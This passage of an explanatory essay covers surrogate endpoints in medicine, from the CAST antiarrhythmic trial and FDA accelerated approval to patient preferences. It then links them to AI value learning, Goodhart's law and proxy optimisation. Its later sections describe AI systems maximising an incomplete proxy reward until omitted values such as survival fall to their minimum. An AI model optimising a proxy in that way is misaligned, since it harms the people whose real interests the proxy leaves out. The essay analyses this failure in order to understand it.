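Suppose a marker has passed these tests and a company now runs a trial that measures only the marker. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) use simulation to find out how different the new trial would have to be before an improvement in the marker could go with harm to patients.

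From an earlier trial, they estimate two curves that give the average outcome at each marker value, one for treated patients and one for untreated patients. They bend both curves at random, within limits they have chosen, and use them to predict outcomes in the new trial. They repeat this 500 times. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the bent curves and S is the marker in the new trial, each round gives a possible treatment effect:

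Δ = average of μ₁(S) in treated patients − average of μ₀(S) in untreated patients

The *resilience probability* is the share of rounds in which the treatment does harm (Δ is below zero). The name is confusing, because a high value means a high risk of harm. Hsiao and colleagues also report a *resilience bound*, the effect that 90% of the rounds exceed, and a *resilience set*, the amounts of bending for which that bound does not fall below zero.

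Researchers tried the method on two HIV trials that compared three drugs with two, the earlier of which was the 1997 trial of indinavir. CD4 count was the marker and viral load was the outcome, so they were testing one marker against another. The resilience probability was 1.4%, but when they allowed the curves to bend much more, the bound fell below zero. The new trial has no data on the outcome, so it can't show how much bending is realistic. The 1.4% is therefore not the chance that the treatment is harmful. The method is more useful for showing how wrong the researchers' assumptions would have to be before they should worry.

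With several earlier trials, researchers can estimate the bending from how much the curves varied between them. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, did this with data on two schizophrenia drugs, risperidone and haloperidol. They treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate trial, with a short symptom scale as the marker and a longer one as the outcome. They then held back two psychiatrists to test the method:

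| | Risperidone patients, short scale | Risperidone patients, long scale | Resilience probability (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | did better | did worse | 0.15 (0.35) |
| Second psychiatrist | did better | did better | 0.02 (0.31) |

Hsiao and Parast conclude that the method can tell the two situations apart. The estimates are in the right order, but both are smaller than their standard errors, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

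The worst-case method of Liu and colleagues gives equally unsettled results. They asked whether the change in kidney function after 18 months could stand in for the change after two years. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in treatment effects the marker is sure to explain. They applied it to a small diet trial three times, each time using a different outside trial to learn how the marker and the outcome were related. The score was 0.60 with a trial of the drug dapagliflozin, 0.28 with another diet trial and 0 with a trial of the drug aliskiren, the largest of the three. The standard errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.27.

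A measurement taken six months early should be an easy case, so a score of 0 shows how cautious the method is. The method also protects against a somewhat different danger from the usual surrogate paradox, because it checks whether effects on the marker and the outcome tend to go together in individual patients. Liu and colleagues say that this alone doesn't rule out a treatment improving the average marker while worsening the average outcome.

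In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not show how closely a treatment's effects on the marker and the outcome match within the same patient. Their method combines several markers into one score. This requires assuming that the treatment affects the outcome only through those markers, and that the markers predict the outcome equally well in the new trial. Both assumptions are hardest to defend for a drug with a new mechanism.

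### Accelerated approval and confirmatory trials

The FDA has not required markers to pass any one of these tests. According to the Institute for Progress, Robert Temple distinguished in the 1980s between "validated" surrogates, which could support full approval, and surrogates that were only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, this distinction became the basis of *accelerated approval*. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a reasonably likely surrogate, but must then run a *confirmatory trial* to show that patients benefit. If it doesn't, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

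Fleming and Powers rank endpoints similarly. Clinical outcomes come first, followed by validated surrogates such as blood pressure, then surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as HIV viral load. Markers that show only that a drug is biologically active, such as CD4 count and hematocrit, come last. Doctors may still find these useful for diagnosis, but Fleming and Powers would not use them as the main endpoint of a definitive trial.

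A surrogate can count as reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit on fairly modest evidence. In 2024 an FDA advisory committee backed minimal residual disease as an endpoint for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers describe the individual-level association in that disease as strong but the trial-level association as weak to moderate. That may be acceptable for a provisional decision, provided the confirmatory trial follows.

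Improving a marker sometimes does help patients. The FDA gave accelerated approval to imatinib, a leukaemia drug, because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of cells with abnormal chromosomes. Hsiao and Parast cite later studies showing that patients also lived longer.

Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, has a much weaker record. The FDA approved it in 2016, against the advice of its scientific staff and an advisory committee, after a small trial found a slight increase in dystrophin, a muscle protein. It then approved three similar drugs because they also increased dystrophin. When the Federation of American Scientists published its memo, no completed study had confirmed that any of the four drugs helped patients.

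In 2021 the FDA again overrode its advisers and approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In the drug's main trials, the agency's statisticians had found no association between the change in amyloid and how patients fared. Aducanumab cost $56,000 a year, and its manufacturer later withdrew it.

*The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported in September that many of the studies the FDA orders companies to do were behind schedule or overdue. One of them concerns Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021, although some of the agency's experts objected that the safety data were too limited. It told the manufacturer to study the drug's safety in 300 more patients. By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21. At that rate it would take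 nearly sixty years to enrol them all.

Meanwhile, the FDA has identified dozens of cases in which Tavneos possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the harms the study was supposed to look for. In April 2026, the FDA proposed to withdraw the approval. The study was a safety study, not a confirmatory trial, but the incentives are similar. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the company has less reason to hurry. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

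### How strict should regulators be?

The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogate markers that it has accepted or would accept. Drug companies treat the table as a list of approved endpoints, so a weak marker can support one new drug after another. The Federation of American Scientists' memo recommends that the FDA add the evidence for each marker, review the markers every year and remove those that fail. It cites a review of 15 validation studies that the FDA had carried out on cancer surrogates. Only one of the studies found a strong correlation with survival.

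Fleming and Powers also argue that when a harm that a small trial missed appears later, doctors can't weigh it against a benefit that nobody has measured. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, received accelerated approval because it reduced relapses in short trials. It later proved to cause an often fatal brain infection. Preventing relapses is worth something to patients, but nobody knew whether the drug also prevented lasting disability, so it was hard to judge whether the benefit justified the risk.

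The Institute for Progress worries more about useful markers that never become available. Researchers began the formal process of qualifying bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in 2013, when decades of trial data already existed, but the FDA did not agree until December 2025. Only four other surrogates were going through the same programme at that time. A marker without that much existing data could take decades to qualify. The Institute also thinks the FDA is strict in the wrong place, because new markers face years of scrutiny while old ones stay in use by precedent.

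Both sides agree that the FDA should re-examine old markers, and both understand why companies won't pay for the work. A company has little to gain from a study that might discredit its own endpoint, or from validating a marker that its competitors could then use for free. The case for public funding is therefore strong whichever side is right about how much evidence to require.

The right standard depends on what patients lose by waiting. If someone has a disease that kills within a year and has no treatment, improvement in a marker with an R² of 0.5 may be reason enough to try a drug. A healthy person with high cholesterol can already take statins, so they lose little by waiting for an outcome trial of a new drug. They might take the new drug for thirty years, so even a small off-target effect could harm them. Lenient approval rules are also much easier to defend if the FDA enforces the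 deadlines for post-approval trials, but at present it often doesn't.

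## Do patients want better markers for their own sake?

Regulators require confirmatory trials on the assumption that patients want a better marker only because they expect better health to follow. If patients wanted a lower reading for its own sake, a drug that lowered it would already have given them what they wanted, and there would be no further benefit to confirm.

Most researchers assume that patients do not want better markers for their own sake. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, turn this assumption into a test by asking whether patients would still accept a treatment's harms and burdens if the marker were the only thing it improved. In their intensive care examples, patients would not be interested in a treatment that raised their blood oxygen if they knew it would not help them live longer, feel better or leave intensive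 care sooner. They would, however, want relief from breathlessness even if nothing else improved.

The woman whose blood pressure fell from 160 to 140 would have no reason to keep taking the pill if it did nothing for her health. But stopping would show only that she values the lower reading less than she minds taking the pill. To find out whether she values the reading for its own sake, she has to imagine getting it with no pill, no cost and no side effects, and ask whether she would still want it. Many people probably wouldn't care either way.

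### What doctors did after CAST

CAST was a real version of this test. In April 1989 doctors learned that encainide and flecainide, which suppressed premature beats, had more than doubled the death rate. They still suppressed those beats just as well, so a doctor who wanted fewer premature beats for their own sake had no reason to stop prescribing the drugs.

Most doctors did stop prescribing the drugs. *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (Anderson, Pratt and colleagues, 1997) reports that US sales of the two drugs fell by 75% after CAST. Doctors are unlikely to have been reacting to anything they had seen themselves, since the national death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no visible rise while the drugs were popular. In Italy, the researcher Fausto Avanzini analysed prescriptions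 for 38,072 heart attack patients in a series of large trials. The share who left hospital on an antiarrhythmic drug fell from 11.9% in 1984–85 to 5.8% in 1991–94, and doctors stopped prescribing flecainide altogether.

Doctors also had other reasons to stop. The FDA limited encainide to life-threatening arrhythmias, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bristol-Myers to Stop Selling Heart Medicine* (1991), and some doctors must have worried about lawsuits. Sales figures can't separate these motives from concern for patients' survival.

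Bristol-Myers Squibb took encainide off the market on 16 December 1991, but kept supplying it free to existing patients whose doctors thought they were doing well on it. The company cited CAST and the growing number of alternatives. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet suggested in *BRISTOL-MYERS SQUIBB PHASING OUT ENKAID* that a bigger reason was the company's own new heart drug, sotalol, which was close to approval. Flecainide stayed on sale. The FDA approved moricizine in 1990, after the first CAST results, and its manufacturer warned 100,000 doctors by letter when the later results came out. Moricizine left the market in 2007 for commercial reasons, according to CDEK's *Active Ingredient History*.

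Doctors were much slower to give up similar drugs that CAST had not tested. Encainide and flecainide belong to *class I*, the antiarrhythmic drugs that block sodium channels, and at their peak they had about a fifth of the market. If that means a fifth of class I sales, a 75% fall would by itself have reduced the class total by about 15%. Anderson and colleagues report that the total fell by only 12% in 1990, so doctors seem to have prescribed the other class I drugs about as much as before. They still wrote 5.5 million class I prescriptions in 1995 and 3.6 million in 1999, according to *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary by the US government research agency AHRQ.

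These doctors probably thought the result applied only to the drugs in the trial, rather than wanting to suppress arrhythmias as an end in itself. Many were also treating atrial fibrillation, which can make people feel ill. AHRQ adds that family doctors and internists prescribed more class I drugs than cardiologists did, and suggests that they may have known less about the trials. In any case, the doctors were choosing for their patients, who might want different things.

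### Patients who still want the better scan

Christopher Booth, a Canadian oncologist, and colleagues ran a test much like this with 100 people who had incurable cancer. They described a patient whose cancer had started in the abdomen, and offered a choice between standard care alone and standard care plus a drug that delayed the cancer's growth on scans but had side effects. Survival was 24 months either way, according to *Patients’ considerations of time toxicity when assessing cancer treatments with marginal benefit*, a later analysis of the same interviews. The researchers then varied how long the drug delayed progression, and repeated the exercise with gains in survival.

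MDedge's *Survival, QoL trump PFS for most patients with cancer* reports that 52% of the 100 patients would refuse a drug that only delayed progression, while 26% would accept it if the delay was between three and nine months. Another 17% wanted the extra treatment even if it delayed nothing. If the drug added six months of life, 71% would take it.

So the standard view describes about half of these patients. The 26% may have valued the delay itself, since a stable scan spares people bad news for a while. The 17% would have taken the drug even if it didn't slow growth, so they can't have wanted slower growth for its own sake. They told the researchers that they wanted to fight, or hoped to defy the survival statistics, which suggests that some of them did not accept that survival was fixed at 24 months. If so, their answers don't show whether they would take a drug they believed would not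 extend their lives.

Beliefs also complicate the case of reassurance. Szabo, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Just Looking to ‘Survive’?*, interviewed 33 Canadians treated for early-stage cancer. Many cared about having a *pathological complete response*, which means that no cancer is left after treatment when a laboratory examines the tissue removed in surgery. For some it was a principal goal, because it gave them hope and peace of mind. Peace of mind is certainly worth having for its own sake. But the patients also believed that a complete response would help them live longer, even after the interviewers told them that the evidence for this was limited. If they stopped believing it, most of the reassurance would probably go too. The good result is then still a means, though it leads to peace of mind as well as, they hope, to a longer life. (One of the researchers works for AstraZeneca,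 which sells cancer drugs and would benefit if regulators gave more weight to such markers.)

Other studies show how much demand for a drug depends on what people believe about its marker. Cherla's *Communication of information about new cancer drugs* describes a survey of 1,105 American adults in May 2025. They read about a woman with lung cancer and a newly approved drug, and said whether they would take it in her place. One group of 212 then learned that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours, and that nobody knew whether it helped patients feel better or live longer. The share likely to take it fell from 67.9% to 53.3%. Over half still wanted it, but this doesn't show that they valued shrinkage in itself. They could have hoped the drug would help, since they knew only that its benefit was unproven, and in the story just 10% of people in the woman's position survive five years.

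Patients will also wait for better evidence. *Preferences for speed of access versus certainty of the survival benefit* (Forrest, 2024) notes that the FDA has justified its flexible rules partly by patients' willingness to accept less certainty in return for earlier access, then tests that claim. The Hospitalist reports that if nothing linked progression-free survival to overall survival, patients would wait about 8 months for weak evidence that a drug prolonged life and almost 22 months for strong evidence. They disliked delay, but they would have had much less reason to wait if they wanted slower progression for its own sake.

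### When the number takes over

Someone who has recorded a number every morning for ten years may come to care about it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this *value capture*. A person starts with a rich value that is hard to put into words, such as health, and adopts a simple measure of it, such as steps per day. Gradually, the person starts making decisions by the measure instead. Nguyen objects to this because the number leaves out much of what the person cared about. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that such measures distort our values but replies that they also help us make decisions when what we value is too complicated to measure. That is a fair point about medicine, because people with diabetes can't feel whether their kidneys will fail in twenty years, but they can act on their HbA1c today.

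In 2003 Christopher Hsee and colleagues produced a mild version of this effect within minutes. They offered people a choice between a short task that earned 60 points and a slightly longer one that earned 100. People could only exchange the points for ice cream, at 60 points for vanilla or 100 for pistachio. Most chose the longer task, even though most said they preferred vanilla. When other participants chose between the same tasks and ice creams without points, most took the short task and the vanilla. The researchers called this *medium maximization*, because people pursued the medium (the points) at the expense of what they could exchange it for.

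New evidence would not have corrected this mistake, because the participants already knew that the points were worthless except for buying ice cream. It would be wrong to conclude that they valued points for their own sake, even though their choices suggest it. Patients have more at stake than the participants did and longer to think, so the experiment shows only that the mistake is possible.

Business researchers use the term *surrogation* for a similar effect, in which managers start treating a measure of the company's strategy as if it were the strategy. In 2012 Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler asked people to act as managers and paid them based on either one measure of a strategy's success or several. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to confuse it with the strategy. A doctor whose bonus depends on patients' HbA1c is in much the same position.

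A man who has tracked his cholesterol for twenty years might learn that his drug won't prevent a heart attack and still want the lower number. By the test, he wants it for its own sake. This needn't be foolish, since plenty of people care about their running times without expecting to live longer. But his doctor should make sure he has understood the evidence and ask how much risk he would take for the lower number. Very few people would accept a higher chance of death in exchange for it.

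### Living longer or feeling better

People do accept a higher risk of death to feel better. Heart failure leaves many patients too breathless to climb stairs. Being able to do more would pass Lima and colleagues' test, but an increase in the amount of blood the heart pumps would not.

Two heart failure drugs gave patients a choice, at least in principle, between exercising for longer and having a lower risk of death. Milrinone helped them exercise for longer but raised their death rate in its randomised trial, PROMISE. Flosequinan relaxes the blood vessels, which reduces the heart's workload. According to Fleming and DeMets, the FDA approved it because it helped people exercise when other drugs had failed or made them ill, but also required a trial of its effect on survival, PROFILE. The trial found a relative risk of death of 1.43, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. Severe heart failure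 kills between 20% and 40% of patients a year. Flosequinan would raise a 30% yearly risk to about 43%.

One patient might refuse to take that risk, however many more stairs the drug let them climb, while another who could no longer leave the house might take it gladly. Neither would be making a mistake, but both would need to know how the drug was likely to affect their daily lives. In PROMISE, patients on milrinone also went into hospital and fainted more often, so the drug offered a worse trade-off than the earlier exercise tests suggested.

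In a 2008 study, Lynne Stevenson and colleagues asked 287 patients in hospital with advanced heart failure how much of their remaining life they would give up for better health. The median answer was three months, but many patients would give up almost nothing and many others would give up a great deal. How ill they felt explained only a little of the difference. After leaving hospital, 68% of the 145 who had been willing to trade valued survival more than before, especially if their symptoms had improved.

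Cancer patients are just as divided. *Quality of life versus length of life considerations in cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a study of women with ovarian cancer in which 57% considered length and quality of life equally important, 33% put quality first and 9% put length first. In another study, women whose ovarian cancer had returned chose aggressive treatment to live longer.

Some surveys put a price on particular symptoms. *Understanding what matters to metastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients* reports the answers of 160 men with advanced prostate cancer. On average, they would give up about:

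- 4.0 months of life for ten more months before a fracture or a painful tumour in the bone
- 4.6 months to go from severe fatigue to none
- 6.4 months to reduce the risk of needing radiation for bone pain from 50% to 20%

These are averages, and some of the men would not trade away their top priority. People can also give strange answers to hypothetical questions. In a Canadian survey, *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, patients appeared willing to accept a 38.4% reduction in five-year survival to avoid short-term side effects, but only 2.1% to reduce long-term ones. Few people seem likely to make the first trade in real life. The same patients would give up 3.7% for a better chance of a complete response, but their preference for this marker was not statistically significant.

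Sometimes patients must weigh a better marker against quality of life. In *A patient survey indicates quality of life and progression-free survival*, 47% of 194 people with multiple myeloma preferred longer progression-free survival with a lower quality of life, and 42% preferred the reverse. We can't tell from these answers whether the first group expected slower progression to lengthen their lives or valued it for its own sake.

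### Learning what a cardiologist wants

Some AI systems face this problem whenever they learn what people value by watching what people do. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward over time. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the system observes someone's actions and looks for a reward that would explain them.

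Such a system might observe an American cardiologist in 1987 who prescribes flecainide to patients with frequent premature beats. The beats go away, and the simplest explanation is that the cardiologist wants fewer of them. A system that adopted this as its goal would keep recommending flecainide even after the CAST results of April 1989, because the drug did suppress the beats.

The difficulty is that two different things could make the prescription worthwhile:

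value of prescribing = a × beats suppressed + b × deaths the cardiologist expects to prevent − cost and side effects

Here *a* is how much the cardiologist cares about the beats themselves, and *b* is how much they care about survival. In 1987 the cardiologist expected the drug to prevent deaths, so either a large *a* or a large *b* would have led to the same prescriptions.

More observations of the same kind don't help. Suppose the system starts with even odds between the two explanations, and both predict that the cardiologist will treat 90% of patients like those in CAST. After ten thousand such prescriptions the odds are still even. Now suppose that after CAST the first explanation still predicts 90%, while the second predicts 5%. The first patient whom the cardiologist leaves untreated shifts the odds to 95 to 10 in favour of survival. After three, if each counts as separate evidence,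 they are more than 800 to 1. (The percentages are invented.)

A cardiologist's reaction to new evidence is therefore far more informative than years of routine practice, but only if the system knows that the cardiologist has heard the evidence. A family doctor who kept prescribing flecainide in 1990 might have cared about premature beats for their own sake, or might not have heard the news.

The system could also have learned something before 1989 from which patients went untreated. In a survey of 65 university cardiologists, *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, more of them treated the beats if the patient had worse heart disease or symptoms such as dizziness. Doctors who wanted fewer beats for their own sake would have treated otherwise healthy people just as readily, so this pattern suggests they were worried about what the beats might lead to.

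Inferring what people want from their choices requires considering what they believe. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour can't show what people want unless one assumes something about how they make decisions, and that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a method that allows for false beliefs when it infers what someone wants. It could represent a cardiologist who wants patients to live and wrongly thinks that flecainide will help. Patients can have false beliefs too. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, few cancer patients knew that the FDA has different approval routes, and some assumed that approval meant a drug was better than standard care. If one of them takes a drug that is known only to shrink tumours, a system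 shouldn't conclude that the patient wants smaller tumours for their own sake, because the patient may believe the drug is better than standard care.

The system could also ask. The question "Would you prescribe this if it made no difference to how long your patients live?" would have shown whether most cardiologists in 1987 wanted a better marker for its own sake. But the system would need to check the answers. *Patient-relevant outcomes*, a review, cites a 2011 study in which people with diabetes ranked the outcomes that trials should measure and placed control of HbA1c above death. Since they can't have meant that they would rather die than have a high reading, perhaps they thought of HbA1c as standing for all the complications of diabetes, or assumed that researchers would count deaths anyway. Asking them about a drug that lowers HbA1c but shortens life would have shown which explanation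 was right.

A system can also make the opposite mistake. If it learned from CAST that only survival matters, it would steer every heart failure patient away from a drug like flosequinan, even one who can't leave the house and would accept a higher risk of death. To advise that patient, it has to ask what they want to be able to do, tell them how the drug affects their risk of dying, and ask again when their symptoms change.

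## Are surrogate failures cases of Goodhart's law?

An AI system that learned from the cardiologist of 1987 to aim for fewer premature beats would be maximising the wrong score. AI researchers distinguish the *proxy reward*, which a system is trained to maximise, from the *true reward*, which measures what its designers want. When a system scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward, they often cite *Goodhart's law*. The best-known failures of surrogate endpoints fit the law only partly, even though surrogate endpoints look like an obvious example of it.

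Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern in the data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". The more popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* attributes that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and argues that the claim can't be right, because Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. In medicine, blood pressure is another counterexample, since doctors have targeted it for decades and lowering it still prevents strokes.

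*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when someone optimises the proxy. It describes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Picking the best of many drugs

In the *regressional* variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error:

proxy = goal + error

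Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a decision-maker who accepts whatever scores above a threshold, much as a regulator approves drugs. With any imperfect marker, some drugs pass because they are good and others because the marker happens to overstate their benefit.

Suppose a company has 20 candidate drugs. Their true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, and the marker's prediction for each drug has a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. On average, the drug with the best prediction appears to prevent about 26 deaths per 1,000 patients but actually prevents about 13. If the company screens 1,000 candidates instead, the drug with the best prediction appears to prevent about 46 but actually prevents about 23.

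Screening more drugs increases the disappointment but also finds a better drug, so the chance that the selected drug causes more deaths than it prevents falls from about 5% to 0.1%. If a few errors were enormous, however, a long search would mostly find those errors, and the selected drug might be no better than average. This variant probably helps explain why drugs' effects on yes-or-no surrogates looked 50% larger in the trials that won approval than in later ones, but it is a poor explanation for a doubled death rate.

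### Pushing a marker too far

The *extremal* variant occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which people learned how it relates to the goal. They may have fitted too simple a rule, or the relationship itself may change outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

ACCORD seems to fit Goodhart's law, because doctors had learned from patients under ordinary care that a lower HbA1c goes with fewer deaths, and the trial then aimed for less than 6.0%. But in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found that within the intensive group, each extra percentage point of average HbA1c went with a 66% higher risk of death. The risk seemed highest in patients whose HbA1c had barely fallen in the first year. We would expect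 the opposite if very low readings were dangerous.

These analyses were not planned in advance, but they suggest that patients who didn't respond received extreme treatment, while no patient's readings were extreme.

Haemoglobin in kidney disease is a better example of the extremal variant. In CHOIR, both groups took the same drug, and the higher target did harm. But a higher target generally meant more of the drug, so the trial can't separate the effect of the haemoglobin level from the effect of the dose. Fluoride may be another example, since the dense new bone it produced was presumably unlike the bone in which doctors had learned that density protects against fractures.

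### Acting on the marker itself

In the *causal* variant, the intervention itself breaks the link between proxy and goal. The version closest to medicine is what Manheim and Garrabrant call *metric manipulation*, changing the proxy and nothing else. For example, a teacher might raise pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, dalcetrapib raised HDL and interleukin-2 raised CD4 counts, but both left patients about as they were.

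CAST fits this variant better than the others. Premature beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, and the damage also raises the risk of sudden death. A drug that removes the sign but leaves the damage will not save many lives. But metric manipulation leaves the goal untouched, so it can't explain why more patients died on the drugs than on placebo.

The extra deaths had another cause, fatal heart rhythms provoked by the drugs. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, especially in people with heart disease. The four variants of Goodhart's law have no separate category for off-target effects like this.

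Treatment can also do harm when the statistical regularity doesn't collapse. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, the regularity that doctors had observed still held in both groups, yet the high dose did harm. This probably doesn't count as a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

A wider definition would include more of these cases. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* treats all Goodhart-like failures as one phenomenon, which arises when a feedback mechanism rewards increases in an imperfect proxy. The market for antiarrhythmic drugs in the 1980s had such a mechanism, because companies developed the drugs, and doctors prescribed them, to suppress premature beats. The failure found in CAST qualifies under this definition, but the market did the optimising, not the drug.

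### Gaming the marker

The *adversarial* variant involves a second party with goals of its own. Its best-known form is the *cobra effect*, named after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A clinic that earns a bonus for lowering its patients' average HbA1c could similarly turn away people whose glucose is hard to control.

Companies can also produce a Goodhart effect without cheating. If regulators approve drugs for lowering LDL, a company has good reason to screen its compounds only for that effect, which makes the regressional variant worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *non-causal cobra effect*. The term fits the drug industry fairly well, given how companies use the FDA's table of surrogate markers.

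Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare* suggests judging healthcare providers on many measures of similar weight, so that cheating on one or two does less damage. That helps against gaming, but none of the large reversals required gaming. For example, Pfizer itself ran the trial that showed torcetrapib was harmful.

### A score that leaves something out

These variants describe how a proxy can fail but not when it must. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that question with a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person can't describe everything they care about, so they give an AI system a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The system then raises the proxy's value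 in small steps for as long as it can.

The following example, adapted from one of Neth's, applies the model to a man with diabetes. Let A be the protection he gets from glucose control and B everything else that treatment can affect, such as his safety from hypoglycaemia. His true utility is A + B, and the system's proxy is A alone. The limit on resources, such as his doctor's time and the amount of treatment his body can tolerate, is:

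2^A + 2^B ≤ 64

Each extra point of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose he starts in the top row and the system works its way down:

| A (the proxy) | B (left out of the proxy) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 5.5 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| 5.9 | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 5.99 | −1.2 | 4.8 |

The man benefits at first. By the last row, a gain of 0.09 in the proxy has cost him 3.3 points of everything else.

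Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute B were above its minimum, the system could raise the proxy further by shifting some resources from B to A, an attribute the proxy includes.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that maximising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough and a condition called *compactness* holds. Compactness loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or makes the world worse than any given level. The paper also simulates a system that recommends online content, with four attributes including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two were in the proxy, true utility eventually fell below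 its starting point.

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If the man's doctor never lets B fall below 4.5, compactness still holds, but the system stops at a true utility of about 9.9, which is better than the 9.6 he started with.

The theorem's condition is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. If there is a limit to how bad things can get for a patient, the theorem doesn't apply. But rescaling utility to have a lowest value, while keeping the ranking of outcomes the same, wouldn't change what the system does or make the patient prefer the result.

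Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in the best affordable state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every affordable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

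If B cannot fall below 4.5, the example meets only Minimal Balance. If B can fall to 0, it also meets Actual Balance, and the man ends at 6.0. Actual Balance is hard to deny when the omitted attribute is survival, because its minimum is death, which no HbA1c reading makes up for.

The model resembles medicine less closely than the example suggests, because its attributes are things a person values in themselves, while an HbA1c reading is valuable only for what it leads to. Neth points out that the proof about omitted attributes still works for such a marker, because it never assumes that true utility rises with the proxy. A more serious limitation, which Neth acknowledges, is that the results concern the long run and don't show whether harm begins after ten steps or ten million.

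CAST corresponds to a part of the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found uninteresting. In the worst case, a system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe response is to switch the system off at once. They set this case aside by assuming an efficient system, which sacrifices other things only as far as the proxy requires. Drugs are not guaranteed to be efficient in this sense. Amiodarone reduced deaths from arrhythmia without raising total deaths, so controlling the heart's rhythm probably did not require the deaths on flecainide.

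Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or repeatedly revising the proxy as conditions change. Neth replies that both remedies require measuring the attributes that people omitted because they were hard to measure. Neth prefers to stop optimizing the proxy when things get worse, but admits that harm may be delayed or have other causes. CAST's placebo group made it possible to tell whether the drugs were causing harm, but doctors who prescribed the same drugs in ordinary practice had no such comparison.

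### Does each improvement still help?

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a different test. It argues that people who assess a surrogate too often ask whether it correlates with the target, when they should ask whether each improvement in the surrogate is matched by an improvement in the target, and whether that continues as optimisation goes on.

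The talk's example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, so the supply of steam keeps adjusting to match demand. A team that optimises a surrogate also relies on feedback. It makes a change, checks the surrogate and keeps the change if the surrogate improved. This is useful only while gains in the surrogate bring gains in the target. In the diabetes example, the surrogate's step from 4 to 5 comes with a gain in the target, but its step from 5 to 5.5 does not.

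A correlation between a marker and patient outcomes can mislead whether it is present or absent. Researchers found one in the Normal Hematocrit trial, even though the high dose did harm. They would find none among cancer drugs that all lengthened life equally, even though every drug helped.

Medical researchers had already reached much of this conclusion. Fleming and DeMets insisted in 1996 that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome, and Margueritte and colleagues judge a surrogate by whether an experiment that uses it predicts the result of an experiment on the real outcome. Trial-level surrogacy measures how well such predictions hold across different treatments. The talk adds that they can hold through many successive improvements and then fail. That seems right, but the only sure way to notice the failure is to keep measuring the real outcome.

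### A drug does not search

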